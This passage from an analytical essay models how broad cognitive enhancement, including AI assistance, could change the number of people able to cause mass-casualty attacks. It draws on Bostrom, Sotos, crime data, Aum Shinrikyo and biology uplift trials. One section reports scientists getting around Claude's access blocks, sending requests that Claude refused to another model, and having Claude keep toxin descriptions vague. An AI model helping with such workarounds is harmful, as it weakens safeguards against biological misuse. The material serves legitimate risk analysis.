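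Longer projects are even more sensitive to changes in ability. Kwok, in a University of Ottawa thesis, reports the security analyst Michael Levi's argument that a terrorist nuclear attack needs 20 steps, and that failure at any of them ends the attempt. If every step had a 0.5 chance of success, about one attempt in a million would succeed. At 0.6 per step, success would be 38 times as likely, and at 0.9 per step about one attempt in eight would succeed. The number of steps therefore protects much less against people who are very good at everything than against people who are mediocre at everything.

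The order of the steps may matter as well as their number. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models firms in which every step is necessary and AI can carry out a run of neighbouring steps, called a chain. In the model, the gains from AI depend on how the steps it can do cluster in the workflow. Giving AI a step that humans do better can even lower costs if that step lies in the middle of a chain. The paper is about firms, but the same reasoning suggests that an assistant that could do only a few scattered steps would help an attacker less than one that could do a run of consecutive steps.

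The 43-fold growth in able people and the 32-fold growth in success are two ways of describing the same gain, so multiplying them would count it twice. In the threshold calculation, a person either can cause a catastrophe or can't, while in the step calculation, success gradually becomes more likely as ability rises.

### One person in place of a team

Kremer assumes one worker per task for simplicity, but notes that n is the number of tasks, not workers. Someone good enough at all five tasks can do the whole project alone.

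Without enhancement, very few people have all the skills that a complex, dangerous project needs. Suppose that a project needs five specialist skills, that 1 person in 100 has each of them, and that the skills are unrelated. The expected number of people in the world with all five is then 0.8. A narrow tool that raised the share of people with one of the skills to 1 in 10 would increase this number to 8. A broad enhancement that did the same for all five skills would increase it to 80,000. In reality, skills tend to go together. A good chemist, for example, is more likely than most people to be a good planner. More people therefore already have all five skills than this calculation suggests, and the proportional increase would be smaller.

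Most would-be attackers need a team. Discover's *Crazy to Worry, or Crazy Not To?* describes a magazine article's estimate that a nuclear attack on an American city would take a year's work, just under twenty trained professionals and about $5.5 million. The main unknown was the supply of enriched uranium.

Any recruit might refuse to take part or go to the police. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, a leader who needs 4 accomplices has a 66% chance that none will, and a leader who needs 18 has a 15% chance. Somebody who can work alone avoids this risk. Replacing a team of 19 with one person would make success nearly seven times as likely, even if that person did every task no better than the team. That person would also have no accomplices to talk them out of it, though an AI assistant that refused to help could still play something like this role.

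Teams also have advantages. Their members work in parallel, so a job that takes five people a year might take one person five years. They catch each other's mistakes, and a leader can replace someone who falls ill. Since broad enhancement also improves persuasion, some leaders would use it to find and keep accomplices rather than work alone.

### Materials, money, time and detection

Greater ability helps much less with steps that depend on other things, such as money or inside help. The Cato Institute quotes a summary of political scientist John Mueller's case against alarm over nuclear terrorism. According to the summary, plotters would need help from government insiders to steal the fuel, and would then have to get it out of the country, probably with security forces chasing them. After that they would need millions of dollars, a safe haven, advanced equipment, specialists, plenty of time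 and a willingness to die. The bomb still might not work, and they would have no way to test it.

Broad enhancement could replace some of the specialists, and a very persuasive plotter might win over an insider, but enhancement wouldn't supply the fuel, the equipment or the safe haven. If all five steps of the project rose from a 0.3 to a 0.6 chance of success, the project would be 32 times as likely to succeed. If the chance of getting the materials stayed at 0.3 and only the other four rose, it would be 16 times as likely. If the chance of getting the materials is 1%, the project can't have more than a 1% chance of success, even if the other steps are certain to succeed.

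Money can limit the number of dangerous actors in the same way. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, by the physician John Sotos (2021), considers how many people could pay for a plague that ends civilisation. It cites figures showing that 2,755 people and families had at least $1 billion, 228 had at least $10 billion, and about two dozen had at least $50 billion. If such a plague cost a billion dollars, making everyone cleverer would hardly increase the number who could afford it. But part of the money would go on hiring scientists, so an enhanced person who didn't need them would need less money.

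An enhancement that speeds up work on a plot also makes the plot more likely to stay hidden, unless the police get faster too. If the police have a 20% chance each year of discovering a plot, one that takes five years has a 33% chance of staying hidden, while one that takes two years has a 64% chance.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper is about technology rather than people's abilities, but changes in either have the same effect in the threshold calculation. A discovery that lowers the required ability by one standard deviation puts exactly as many people above the threshold as an enhancement that raises everyone's ability by one standard deviation.

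Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided one through luck rather than care. To make an atomic bomb, a state needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew this before physicists worked it out. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a few household items, governments could not have kept the secret or removed the materials, and many cities would have been destroyed.

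The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, at some point it will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems.
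- People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. This is much less severe than ultimate harm, which has to be permanent. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* identifies an earlier version of the idea in Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords on nuclear weapons.

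Of the vulnerabilities that Bostrom discusses, the one relevant to enhancement is that mass destruction could become too easy for individuals or small groups. How easy is too easy depends on how much damage one success does. Bostrom imagines a world where a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a disease that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

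Bostrom estimates that even if improving people's values halved the apocalyptic residual, this kind of risk would fall by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation, and that the number could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the residual makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the old size and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number is equally likely to lie anywhere on that scale across four powers of ten, the chance that it falls within the gap is 0.3/4, or about 8%.

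Reducing malice helps most while people who are both able and malicious are still rare. In the threshold calculation, where one such person is enough, halving the malicious group cuts the chance of at least one such person from 22% to 12% when the expected number starts at 0.25. When it starts at 11, the same change leaves the chance at over 99%.

Bostrom's general remedy for this kind of vulnerability is preventive policing thorough enough that the authorities could intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. He describes a world where everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that such surveillance has serious potential downsides but barely discusses them in the paper.

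### How long a civilisation would last

Bostrom gives no formula for how quickly a vulnerable world would come to grief. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, does, because he wanted to know why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. In his model, E people or groups each have the means to end civilisation, and each has the same probability P of using them in any given year. They act independently, E and P never change, and the first use always succeeds. The probability that civilisation lasts y years is then

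(1 − P)^(E × y).

This is the earlier at-least-one formula with years added. Setting it equal to one half gives a median lifetime of about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

Sotos thought that E was about 2 at the time of writing, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, but that biotechnology could raise it enormously. He counted the people who had published papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found more than 1.5 million, of whom almost 180,000 had written at least five. He accepted that far fewer were engineering organisms, but took the figure as a sign of how many people already had hands-on skills.

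In his 2021 paper, Sotos considered several cases in which each member of a group has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation. Civilisation's median lifetime is 231 years with 3,000 such people, 23 years with 30,000, and 3.8 years with 180,000. If broad enhancement multiplied the group of 3,000 by 43, the factor from the threshold calculation, the median would fall to about 5 years.

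One very dangerous person can matter more than thousands of slightly dangerous ones. When Sotos gave each of the 2,755 billionaires a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the median time to catastrophe was 251 years. Raising the chance for just one of them to 15% cut the median to 4.2 years. Adding one more person with a one-in-a-million chance to a group of 3,000 such people shortens the median by only 28 days.

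Two details of the model make it less directly relevant to misuse. P covers every reason someone might trigger the catastrophe, including incompetence and bad design as well as malice. E counts only people who could both make a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale despite any defences, so it would exclude a scientist who knew how to make a dangerous virus if vaccines would stop it.

The inputs for the case of 180,000 people imply that civilisation had about a 14% chance of lasting from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026. Its survival is some evidence that E or P was lower, although nobody would be here to observe the opposite result.

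Cooper's 2013 model, which Sotos generalised, shows how much the expected time to catastrophe depends on whether catastrophe means extinction or a collapse in population. The model assumed 10 billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. The average time to extinction was 8,000 years, but these assumptions imply about a thousand releases in the first year, so the human population would be tiny for nearly all of that time.

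### Objections to the models

All these calculations assume that the ability needed to cause a catastrophe stays fixed. This is reasonable for some steps, since a virus doesn't become harder to understand when more people understand it. But other steps are contests, and a plotter who has to outwit the police gains nothing from an enhancement that improves the police by the same amount. Better defences could also raise the ability that an attack requires. If the threshold rises by one standard deviation when everyone's ability does, the number of people above it stays at 253,000.

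The 43-fold growth also depends on the exact shape of the bell curve far from its centre, where there are too few people to measure it well. The logistic distribution resembles the usual bell curve near the middle but has thicker tails. On that curve, 5.7 million people would be above the threshold before enhancement, and the same enhancement would raise the number roughly sixfold, to about 35 million.

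The assumption that people act independently is also doubtful. Bostrom expects that a first attack would give other people the idea, making malice more common just when its effects had become obvious. A narrow escape might instead lead governments to tighten security. Sotos leaves out such effects.

Assuming that the steps are independent tends to understate the risk. Suppose half of all groups have a 0.5 chance at each of the five steps and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average at each step is still 0.3, but the average chance of completing the project is 1.6%, more than six times the earlier figure of 0.24%. Nearly all of the risk comes from the groups that are good at every step, and broad enhancement would create more of them.

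People can also retry failed steps. Someone with a 0.3 chance of success at each step and three tries at each would complete the project 12% of the time, more often than the broadly enhanced person with one try at each. Retrying takes time and materials and gives the police more chances to notice, so it can make up for lower ability only where time and materials are plentiful.

Attackers don't have to follow a fixed list of steps either. Downes and Hobbs point out that when airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, which killed as many civilians. Writing about AI risk in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly say that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but analysts have to look for other routes before drawing conclusions about the overall risk. They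 also warn that multiplying factors together implies that the risk is zero whenever any factor is zero, an assumption that needs a separate justification in each case. Better planning would help an attacker find a way around a blocked step, so a model that assumes a fixed chain of steps leaves out another advantage of broad enhancement.

The rate of malice is the weakest input, because nobody has good data on it. Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning there is too little relevant evidence for any analyst to put a meaningful number on it. They found expert estimates of its annual probability ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two. The gap may be slightly narrower, though still enormous, because *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) cites the source of the high estimate for a range of 1% to 50% over a decade, not a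 year.

According to BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, a commentary from a security think tank, Bunn assumed in his model that there were two capable groups, each with a 0.3 chance per year of trying to get nuclear material. Downes and Hobbs report his result as a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade. Together, these figures imply that about 6% of attempts would succeed. If an enhancement doubled both the number of groups and their chance of success, the chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade would be about 75%. But the starting number of groups is based on just two historical examples, neither of which got the material. Bunn presented the model as a way to make assumptions explicit and compare policies, and Downes and Hobbs agree that models are useful for that.

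For a given average rate of malice, uncertainty about the true rate lowers the chance that at least one able person is malicious. If we know that exactly one in a million people is malicious, the 10.8 million able people in the earlier example almost certainly include at least one. If there is instead a 90% chance that the rate is one in 100 million and a 10% chance that it is about ten in a million, the average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one malicious person falls to 19%. Sotos says that letting P vary around its average would shorten civilisation's expected lifetime. That is correct if some people are more dangerous than others, but if we are unsure how dangerous everyone is, civilisation's chance of surviving for a given time goes up.

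The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post replying to Bostrom, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that focusing on extreme but very unlikely scenarios leads to bad policy. The lack of data is a fair complaint against anyone who claims to know that E, the expected number of able and malicious people, is rising. But a record of past attacks could easily fail to show a rise. If E rose a hundredfold, from 0.0025 to 0.25, there would still be a 78% chance that no such person existed, and so no attack to count. Measuring what people can do with a given tool would reveal such a change much sooner.

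## Whether more capable people are less likely to want mass harm

If better thinking also made people kinder, broad enhancement would reduce malice while it raised ability. Harris comes close to believing this. He argues that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, and his main example is racism. Douglas had suggested that weakening someone's aversion to certain racial groups could improve them morally. Harris replied that such an aversion usually rests on false beliefs about the group, which education and clearer reasoning can correct, and is unlikely to be a brute reaction like a dislike of spiders. He thinks that education, public disapproval and legislation have already reduced racism dramatically over the past century.

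Some would-be mass killers may be making factual errors that a better reasoner might notice, such as expecting a massacre to bring on a golden age. But someone who wants revenge on the world may not be making any mistake that greater intelligence would correct.

Persson and Savulescu agreed that learning the facts can weaken racism, but thought that some hostility to outsiders remains even after people learn it has no basis. They suspected that public anti-racism often hides a xenophobia that breaks out when resources run short, and gave Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s as examples. They said that to be good, people must know what is right and want it strongly enough to overcome selfish and tribal impulses. It is unclear how cognitive enhancement could help someone who knows what is right but doesn't do it. They thought this might explain why morals have improved so much less than technology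 since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates.

Harris partly agrees, writing that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, and that expertise in ethics means being better at knowing the good, not at doing it. So the disagreement is mostly about how much wrongdoing comes from error and how much from weak or bad motives.

Historical evidence doesn't settle whether more capable people are less likely to want mass harm. Persson and Savulescu quote Steven Pinker's calculation that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, not 100 million, if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society. The lower death toll could mean that educated people are less violent, but police and courts might explain it equally well. Persson and Savulescu answer that a single outbreak of violence could now cause ultimate harm.

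### Whether wisdom is part of intelligence

The philosophers Adam Carter and Emma Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that cognitive and moral enhancement each require part of the other. They define an enhancement by its aim, which for cognitive enhancement is cognitive flourishing. They think Persson and Savulescu wrongly equate this flourishing with having as much knowledge as possible. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he can no longer make everyday decisions or follow a conversation. Derek knows more facts than most people but lacks wisdom, so his intellectual life is going badly. Most writers on wisdom think it is incompatible with wickedness. If they are right, an enhancement that made people wiser would also make them morally better.

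Carter and Gordon also argue that moral enhancement must involve improving how people think. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen moral emotions such as sympathy, gratitude and proper anger. According to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, to be angry with someone is to judge that they have wronged you. If emotions are even partly judgements, improving them involves improving how people think.

This argument is about what the word "enhancement" should cover, and it offers little reassurance about actual drugs and AI assistants. If cognitive enhancement in the full sense has to promote wisdom, modafinil probably doesn't qualify, but that doesn't make it any safer. Carter and Gordon deny that cognitive enhancement is sufficient for moral enhancement. They recommend that people stop sorting enhancements into cognitive and moral ones and instead ask whether each one will make people treat one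 another better and whether it makes destructive technology more likely, which are questions that need evidence.

### Intelligence and violent crime

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, linked Swedish registers for 700,514 men born from 1961 to 1975. The men had taken an intelligence test at about 18 for compulsory military service, and the crime register showed their convictions up to 2009. Violent crimes included homicide, assault, robbery, threats and arson, but not sexual offences.

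Among full brothers, those with a violent conviction scored an average of 0.72 standard deviations, or about 10 IQ points, lower than those without one. Violent crime kept getting rarer up to the top of the scale, and men convicted of homicide scored no higher than other violent men. From the regression and the 6.6% of full brothers who had a violent conviction, we estimate that about 5.4% of men of average ability would have one, compared with 2.3% of men one standard deviation above average.

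Intelligence may not be the cause of the link, because clever boys may also come from richer or calmer homes. Adjusting for family income, single mothers and town size barely changed the link. Comparing brothers weakened it much more, since brothers share many influences that registers don't record. Each extra point on the nine-point test was associated with a drop of 0.19 in the regression's measure of violent tendency among men in general, but only 0.10 between full brothers. Test errors also weaken comparisons between brothers, but at any plausible level of accuracy, they alone would have reduced the figure only to between 0.14 and 0.17. Family background therefore explains part of the link, but probably not all of it.

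With the brothers' figure, an extra standard deviation of ability would lower the chance of a conviction from 5.4% to 3.5%, a fall of about a third. Even this may overstate the effect of intelligence, because a boy who is already getting into trouble may score lower if he skips school or doesn't bother with the test.

Even if the whole effect found in Sweden is causal and would-be mass killers respond in the same way, an effect of that size would help but come nowhere near cancelling the growth in ability. A fall of a third is close to the 39% assumed in the earlier threshold calculation, where enhancement still made people who were both able and malicious about 40 times as common.

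### Why averages miss a tiny group

Crime statistics mostly describe people very unlike someone planning a catastrophe. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1 % of the population*, studied 2.4 million people in Sweden and found that 1% of them accounted for 63% of violent convictions. That is about 24,000 people, a small group in criminology, but if one person in a million wants a catastrophe, the same population would contain only two or three of them.

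Frisell and colleagues' sample would be expected to contain less than one. It also included very few people with the relevant ability. The test's top band held about 4% of men, or 28,000, of whom perhaps 22 would have been four standard deviations above average, and the test could not separate those 22 from the rest.

A few clever killers could also be in the data without noticeably changing the average. Roughly 15,700 of the full brothers had a violent conviction. If five of them had been ideologues with the top score, they would have raised the group's average by less than 0.002 of a point. The link between ability and violence could therefore run in opposite directions for ordinary assaults and planned massacres.

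Research on terrorists is more directly relevant. In *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Engineers were three to four times as common on the list as their share of university students would predict. Gambetta and Hertog suggested that engineers in these countries felt deprived of the careers they had expected, and that a certain mindset was more common among engineers. They thought this more plausible than the obvious explanation that the groups recruit engineers for their technical skills.

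The excess of engineers depends on the ideology. In *Engineers of jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog found no engineers among left-wing extremists, where students of the social sciences and humanities were prominent. A technical education therefore doesn't seem to make people violent in general, but a university education plainly doesn't prevent violence. The comparison is between kinds of student, so it can't show whether graduates are more or less violent than people who never went to university. Almost no engineers are terrorists. If 1 student in 100,000 joined a violent group, a fourfold excess would mean 4 engineers in 100,000.

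### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara, had about 10,000 members in Japan, plenty of money and many well-educated recruits. Seiichi Endo, who ran its biological programme, had been a graduate student in biology at Kyoto University, and its chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree. The five men who released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 had all studied science, engineering or medicine. One of them, the heart surgeon Ikuo Hayashi, later testified that he hesitated when he saw the passengers. He released the sarin anyway, which is the kind of failure that Persson and Savulescu have in mind.

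The subway attack killed 14 people, counting later deaths, and injured thousands. An earlier sarin attack in Matsumoto killed eight. The cult also tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but nobody is known to have died from those attempts.

Aum's leaders wanted to kill on a huge scale but lacked the ability, partly for organisational reasons. Researchers led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed imprisoned members and concluded that the cult's strict hierarchy made weapons programmes easy to start and fund but distorted how members developed and judged them. A plant meant to mass-produce sarin never worked properly. The cult then prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

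Broad enhancement might have fixed some of these problems, since better planners and scientists would have made fewer mistakes, but it would have done less about followers' fear of contradicting their leader.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

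If the FBI was right, the attacker had far more relevant skill than Aum's biologists and had authorised access to the material. But he does not seem to have wanted to kill very large numbers of people. Investigators suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for a struggling anthrax vaccine programme. Some of the letters named anthrax and others told the reader to take penicillin, which someone seeking as many deaths as possible would be unlikely to do.

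The laboratory's vetting had also missed Ivins's history of mental illness. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that this history would have disqualified him from a security clearance. Scientific training and a respectable post are therefore weak evidence of good intentions, although we can't tell how weak from one disputed case.

### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's AI model, Claude, for work that could support biological weapons. The scientists or their intermediaries got around blocks on users in certain countries.

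- One group wanted help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.
- A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan and analyse work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards confined this work to its weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical.
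- A customer of an account reseller had Claude draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to understand how to weaken such viruses.
- A researcher on a state-supported programme built a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones. The declared purpose was to find medicines such as painkillers.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions of them vague in progress reports.

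Anthropic established that these scientists had concealed who or where they were and that their research could serve both medicine and weapons, but not that any of them wanted to hurt anyone. "We do not assert that they intended harm", the company wrote. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic withheld the scientists' names partly because it was unsure of their aims.

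The press did not always keep this distinction. In CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), Lauren Fichten quoted Anthropic's phrase about uses that "could support" weapons development. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, leaves out the "could".

Everyone in a blocked country has to get around the block to use Claude, whatever they want it for, so the evasion is less suspicious than it looks. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quoted Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, who said that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme but that these scientists may simply have wanted the best tools for their careers. Koblentz added that the diseases are real public health threats and that the American military studies such diseases too. In the chikungunya case, the platform's developer also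 arranged for another company's model to receive the requests that Claude refused, but an honest virologist might also want to avoid refusals. The request for vague descriptions is harder to explain, though a scientist guarding unpublished results might make it too.

Capable people can also work towards mass harm without wanting it. Anthropic cites the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, and some learned the real purpose only after a promotion. In a state programme like this, the values of a few directors matter more than the share of scientists who want to do harm.

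### How common malice could be among capable people

The five cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because nobody knows how many of these scientists, if any, meant harm. Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A record without attacks gives a rough upper limit. Take the almost 180,000 people in Sotos's count who had each published at least five papers on genetic techniques by 2015, and suppose that all of them were able to attempt a biological catastrophe. As far as the public record shows, none of them tried from 2016 to 2023. If each had a probability r of trying during those eight years, the chance of such a clean record would be

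(1 − r)^180,000.

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when r is about 1 in 60,000, so a rate much higher than that is unlikely. But a rate of one in a million would still produce a clean record 84% of the time. To rule out that rate with the same confidence, we would need a clean record from about 3 million able people.

Even the limit of 1 in 60,000 is probably too optimistic. If only a tenth of these scientists had the necessary skills, the limit rises to 1 in 6,000. Some failed attempts may also have gone unnoticed, as Aum's biological attacks did until police arrested its members. Capable people are also better at hiding their intentions. Anthropic similarly says that openly stated malice among its users is often a sign of low sophistication. Records of known plots will therefore tend to make malicious people look less able than they are.

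Aum Shinrikyo shows that some scientifically trained people want to cause mass harm. This case isn't enough to estimate what share do, because one leader recruited all of the group's scientists, so they aren't independent cases.

The limit also applies only to people who are already capable. Most of them spent years in training, under supervisors who might have noticed something wrong, and have careers to lose. An enhancement that let people skip that training would produce capable people who had never been screened in this way. Some of them might have wanted mass death for years but never attempted it because they knew they would fail, so no count of past attempts includes them.

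## What trials show about AI assistance and dangerous skills

An uplift trial tests whether a tool lets people do something they could not do without it. Researchers recruit volunteers, give an AI assistant to a random half of them and set everyone the same tasks. The assignment has to be random because people who choose to use AI may be more motivated or cleverer than those who don't. With random assignment and enough volunteers, the two groups should start out similar, so a large gap in their results is probably due to the AI.

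The baseline group works without AI but usually has internet access, because a would-be attacker already has it. Judges must be able to score the outcome without knowing who had AI help. Trials of dangerous skills use harmless tasks that need similar abilities. These trials can measure what people are able to do, but not how many would want to do harm.

AI assistance is the best-measured kind of broad enhancement, mainly because researchers can easily provide it and take it away. To run the same trial on embryo selection, they would need parents willing to be randomly assigned to choose an embryo or not, and would then have to wait about twenty years for the children to grow up. Drug trials are easier, but they have mostly measured things like memory and attention, not whether somebody can finish a difficult project.

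### The Active Site laboratory trial

The largest laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had spent at most two weeks doing the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the trial with funding from a charity and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body.

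Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the safety filters that normally screen dangerous requests were off. Over eight weeks, the volunteers could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use AI. They received goals instead of instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers collected the finished samples and shuffled them so that the staff who scored them couldn't tell which group each came from.

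The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

A difference of one person is not evidence that AI makes novices worse. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is therefore good evidence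 against the very large effect they had planned for, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

They then pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. If that gain applied independently to each of the three core tasks, it would make completing all of them 2.9 times as likely, as in the earlier calculations for projects with several steps. But the same model's estimate for the whole core workflow was only 1.32 times. One likely reason is that the few people able to do the hardest task could mostly do the others anyway.

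People with AI also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps come in sequence and a group that gets more people through the first step of a task will tend to stay ahead at the later ones. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those who succeeded with AI also did so about six days sooner.

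Volunteers in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, those with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. But people who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so greater use might not have changed the results much.

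The success rates of 5% and 7% don't measure how many novices could do this at home. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which may be the hardest things for an attacker to get, and it let people do the tasks separately instead of linking them into one project. But a determined attacker could spend years on the work instead of eight weeks of half-days.

### Novices working at a computer

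The results were very different when novices only had to answer questions and write code. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, collaborated on the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who could program, each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

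Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of being correct as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was just over 17% with AI and about 5% with only the internet, a ratio of roughly three and a half.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores existed. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without AI. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novices with AI were also overconfident, and were right about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident.

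On most of the problem sets, the best AI model working alone did better than novices using AI. In molecular biology, the model scored 49% and the novices scored 25%. Many novices would therefore have done better by copying the best model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that deferring more to the AI was associated with better results, so novices might improve by learning to trust it, at least on questions it can answer.

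AI made no difference to novices' performance on one problem set, a long virology task. They scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the need for AI to find it. If so, some of the uplift on other problem sets came from AI finding the right information, and AI would help less in subjects where a good guide is easy to find. But the result is hard to interpret because part of the instructions was missing by mistake and some models refused to help.

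### Why the laboratory result was smaller

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the two studies' intervals barely overlap. In terms of success rates, the computer study's interval begins at about 2.4 and the laboratory trial's ends at 2.62. The studies also measured different things. Novices at a computer can submit an answer they don't understand, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the procedure, often over several days, and one mistake can ruin the work.

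Other evidence fits this. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set, which is close to the result of the computer study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Trained researchers seem to have the same experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

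One result points the other way. UK AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the AI more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't say how many would have succeeded with the internet alone, so the uplift is unknown. The correlation may also arise because people whose experiments are going well have more to ask about. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared AI with the internet alone, using staff who had never done this kind of work. But Hong and colleagues class it among studies with ten participants or fewer, far too few to measure a moderate effect.

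### Tacit knowledge

A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, defines this as skills and insights that are hard to write down or teach because they come from experience, context or muscle memory. It includes judgement that experts could write down but usually haven't, physical skills such as handling cells without contaminating them, and know-how spread across a team. If dangerous work depends on such knowledge, an assistant that communicates mostly in text can't supply all of it.

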